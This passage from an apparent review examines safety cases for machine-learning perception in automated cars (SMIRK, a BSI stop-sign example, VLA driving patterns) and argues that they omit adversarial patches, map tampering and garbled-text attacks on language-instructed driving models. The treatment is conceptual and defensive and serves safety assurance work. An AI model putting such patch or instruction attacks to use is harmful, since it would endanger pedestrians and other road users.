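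A complete AMLAS case can still leave attacks out. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) produced all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS requires for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. When the radar reports an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that look unlike the training data. The case covers an otherwise empty country road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.

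Borg and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks and give security a low priority on the grounds that SOTIF excludes such attacks. This is understandable for a demonstrator that they say nobody should ever use in a real vehicle. But they also followed AMLAS, under which a pattern that hides a pedestrian would be relevant. Their log of erroneous behaviour covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the anomaly detector's weakness at close range, but no adversarial inputs.

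The omission matters because the anomaly detector, which is meant to stop the car from braking for objects such as cones, could also be attacked. An unusual pattern on someone's clothes might make it reject a real pedestrian whom the first network has found. On the verification images, the detector raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 m from 0.18% to 3.2%, which is still below the permitted 7%. In the system tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23, but none of the pedestrians wore an adversarial pattern.

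*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for BSI, applies the standard to a traffic-sign detector. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 m of the sign and place it within 1.2 m of its true position. It must perform well in rain, fog, glare and different light levels, and when a sign is damaged or up to half covered.

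The list does not include deliberate attacks. A detector that tolerates damaged signs may still fail on a sign with an adversarial sticker, even if the two look similar, because the sticker is designed to mislead the network.

UL 4600 is a safety standard for products that operate without human supervision. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the third edition added driverless trucks. UL describes a claim-based approach in which the standard prescribes the topics a safety case must address. The standard includes a general requirement for a security plan but excludes the details of information security. It does cover physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. A printed adversarial pattern is physical but damages nothing, so a developer should state which part of the safety case covers it.

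The newest patterns are for driving models that accept spoken or written instructions. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, propose one GSN pattern for arguing that a car rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it follows safe ones. They apply both to SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in the CARLA simulator, in situations such as overtaking, reversing and crossing a junction.

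They leave adversarial language to future work. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested two other driving models, garbled text disturbed the models more than clearly worded malicious instructions did. A carmaker could therefore show that its car rejects every dangerous instruction on a list and still overlook garbled text, the more effective attack.

### From crash risk to errors in single images

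Many safety cases make one claim about the whole vehicle and another about the network, but do not connect the two. Salay and colleagues illustrate this with two sample claims from the safety-case templates of Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021). The first is that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the second is that YOLOv3 correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images that contain them. The templates do not explain how the second figure affects the first.

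Salay and colleagues supply the missing link by treating the permitted crash risk as a budget. They divide it among dangerous situations, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, and split the risk in each situation into three factors:

crash risk = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the situation arises. The misperception rate is the chance that the network makes a dangerous series of errors in that situation, and the crash rate is the chance that such a series ends in a crash. In their case study, they cautiously set the crash rate to 1. They then break down the misperception rate by viewing conditions, such as rain or poor light, and derive limits on errors in single images. These limits count only dangerous errors, such as missing a vehicle within 20 m.

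An engineer could add "an adversarial patch is in view" as another viewing condition, but two simplifications that often work for weather would then give wrong results.

The first is to assume that the viewing condition is unrelated to the traffic situation. Salay and colleagues note that this is often true but not always, since rain reduces both visibility and grip. An attacker can deliberately violate the assumption by choosing a busy junction. In the junction example, an engineer who assumed the fleet-wide average of 2% cross traffic would expect 4 dangerous failures a day in total, but the actual number was 42.

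The second is to assume that errors in successive images are independent. Salay and colleagues contrast rain, which may disturb each image separately, with a car whose reflective surface repeatedly causes the same error. A patch is more like the reflective surface. Suppose the network misses the sign in half of all images, and the tracker drops a sign after six misses in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of missing the sign in a given six images in a row is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If the patch works either in all six or in none, the chance is 50%.

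Their method allows for sampling error by adding a margin based on the observed error rate. This margin shrinks to zero if a test finds no errors, however few images it used. For such a test, the 3/n rule, where n is the number of images, gives a safer upper limit on the error rate.

### Thresholds without a reason

A budget shows what each threshold is for, which is not always clear in published safety cases. Hawkins requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for the stop-sign detector. He explains that engineers must justify this figure by showing that it satisfies the vehicle-level requirements, but he does not give the justification. SMIRK's accuracy threshold of 93% comes from an illustrative example in AMLAS, although Borg and colleagues checked it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests.

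Another SMIRK threshold differs between the written requirement and the table of results. The requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the network misses a pedestrian at most once. The table, possibly by mistake, allows more than one miss in 3% of sequences instead of 1%. With the anomaly detector switched on, 2.3% of sequences had more than one miss, so the system meets the table's limit but fails the written requirement.

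An average detection rate can hide the effect of an attack. If engineers calculate the 95% detection rate in the BSI example over all signs together, a detector that always finds 19 signs and never finds the twentieth will pass. A patch produces this kind of failure. A limit for each approach to a sign or a limit on consecutive misses would expose it.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues point out that engineers can infer little about how a network performs in rain from its resistance to pixel changes of less than 0.06. They want engineers to translate such results into quantities that matter for the system, such as steering angles. For a patch, useful quantities would be its size in centimetres and the distances at which it hides the sign.

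### A threat model that fits the evidence too well

A developer can also make a claim easier to support by narrowing the threat model. Suppose a team has proved that its detector withstands any single patch covering up to 2% of the image, and then writes "one patch, up to 2% of the image" into the claim's context. All the claims below it may be true, but an attacker could still fool the car's detector with two patches.

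Reviewers can easily overlook the choice of threat model when it is stated as context, because context in GSN needs no evidence. G2 in the stop-sign branch makes the choice a claim that someone has to defend. If security engineers fix the threat model before testing starts, the developer has to explain any later change.

A similar bias can arise when engineers fill in a pattern. In Yu and colleagues' procedure, engineers search the system's documentation for a suitable solution for each of the lowest claims. Because they are looking for support, they are unlikely to find an adversarial patch that refutes the claim.

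One remedy is to record *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. According to Salay and colleagues, the templates of Bloomfield and colleagues put particular emphasis on finding them. For the stop-sign branch, they could include:

- *A stronger attack may exist* (against G4). The carmaker can hire an independent team to look for one, but a failed search only reduces the doubt.
- *The map lacks temporary signs* (against G5). The carmaker can keep the car away from roadworks or test it there separately.
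- *Someone may publish a working pattern* (against G3). Nobody can rule this out before release, so the doubt stays open, together with a plan for what to do if it happens.

An assessor can then see which doubts remain and decide whether the car is safe enough despite them. The list can include only what its writers think of, which is a strong reason to involve outside attackers.

The SMIRK, BSI and SimLingo examples report no tests by independent attackers. Borg and colleagues evaluated the SMIRK safety case through workshops, inspections and peer review. In the BSI example, people outside the development team create the verification data, but they look for difficult weather and obscured signs rather than attacks. SMIRK would be a good first system to test this way, because its code, trained networks and 185 GB of data are public. An outside team could attack it with full knowledge of the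 system and compare the results with the claims in the safety case.

### Claims that safety and security teams share

Salay and colleagues assume that all other parts of the automated driving system work as designed. A printed pattern does not violate this assumption, because the camera, tracker and brakes still work correctly. But someone who tampers with the stored map could delete a stop line and disable the supervision function. G5 would then be false even though the function had passed every test.

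The safety case therefore needs a claim such as "only genuine map updates reach the car". Security engineers already have the evidence for it, including the TARA and tests of how the car checks digital signatures. An away goal lets the safety case and the cybersecurity case refer to the same argument, so neither team has to assume what the other has shown. If security engineers later find a flaw in the update system, the safety engineers can see at once that G5 is affected. However, a mistake in the shared claim weakens both cases.

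The first argument pattern in AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements given to the network are correct, and leaves the evidence for this to the safety case for the whole system. As with ISO/PAS 8800, a requirement about patches will be missing if the vehicle engineers never considered attacks.

### Keeping the case valid after release

A safety case describes a particular car at a particular time. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance warn that assurance completed at the design stage can quickly become obsolete. For adversarial inputs, this can happen because the network or the attacks change.

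AMLAS requires engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. The structure that Salay and colleagues propose limits this work, because only the claims about errors in single images depend directly on the network, so the other claims can usually stay unchanged.

This saves less effort for attacks. A retrained network may resist the old patch but fail against a new one, so engineers have to optimise the attack again before they repeat the tests. The new patch may also cause longer sequences of misses, which would change how single-image errors combine. In the stop-sign branch, the 3,000 closed-loop runs that support G4 would therefore have to be repeated for each new version of the network.

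Lee and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an outside company maintains a large language model and may change it without the system owner's control. A carmaker could face the same problem if a supplier maintained its driving model. Cars on the road might then run a different version from the one the carmaker tested. A contract that forbids changes without notice would help, as would a check in the car that blocks any version the safety case does not cover.

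A new attack can undermine the case even if nothing in the car has changed. The field monitoring that ISO 21448 requires gives the carmaker a process for noticing this, provided it has decided in advance which events reopen which claims:

| Event | Claims to reopen | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish an attack on a similar detector | G2, G4 | Adapt the attack to the car's own network and repeat the closed-loop runs |
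| Many cars miss the same mapped sign | G3, G4 | Inspect the junction and lower the speed limit there |
| A car crosses a stop line that the map does not show | G5 | Correct the map and search for similar gaps |
| A drill or a real response takes longer than a day | G3, G6 | Recalculate how many encounters the delay allows |

Field data can also partly test the assumption in G3. Cars that report missed mapped signs send no report when a patch fails to hide the sign, so the carmaker will undercount encounters with patches. The count will still include most of the dangerous encounters at mapped signs.

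Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use their estimate of the detector's reliability, described earlier, to recalculate confidence in the safety argument while the car is driving. An adversarial patch might not lower that estimate on a clear day, so a carmaker could add reports from other cars. Confidence would then fall near a junction where several cars have just missed the sign.

A carmaker can reopen a claim without taking every car off the road. If the doubt concerns one junction, the carmaker can route cars around that junction. If a published pattern defeats the detector everywhere, the supervision function still protects cars at mapped signs, but the evidence no longer supports driving through roadworks with temporary signs. The carmaker should then suspend that use until it has new test results.
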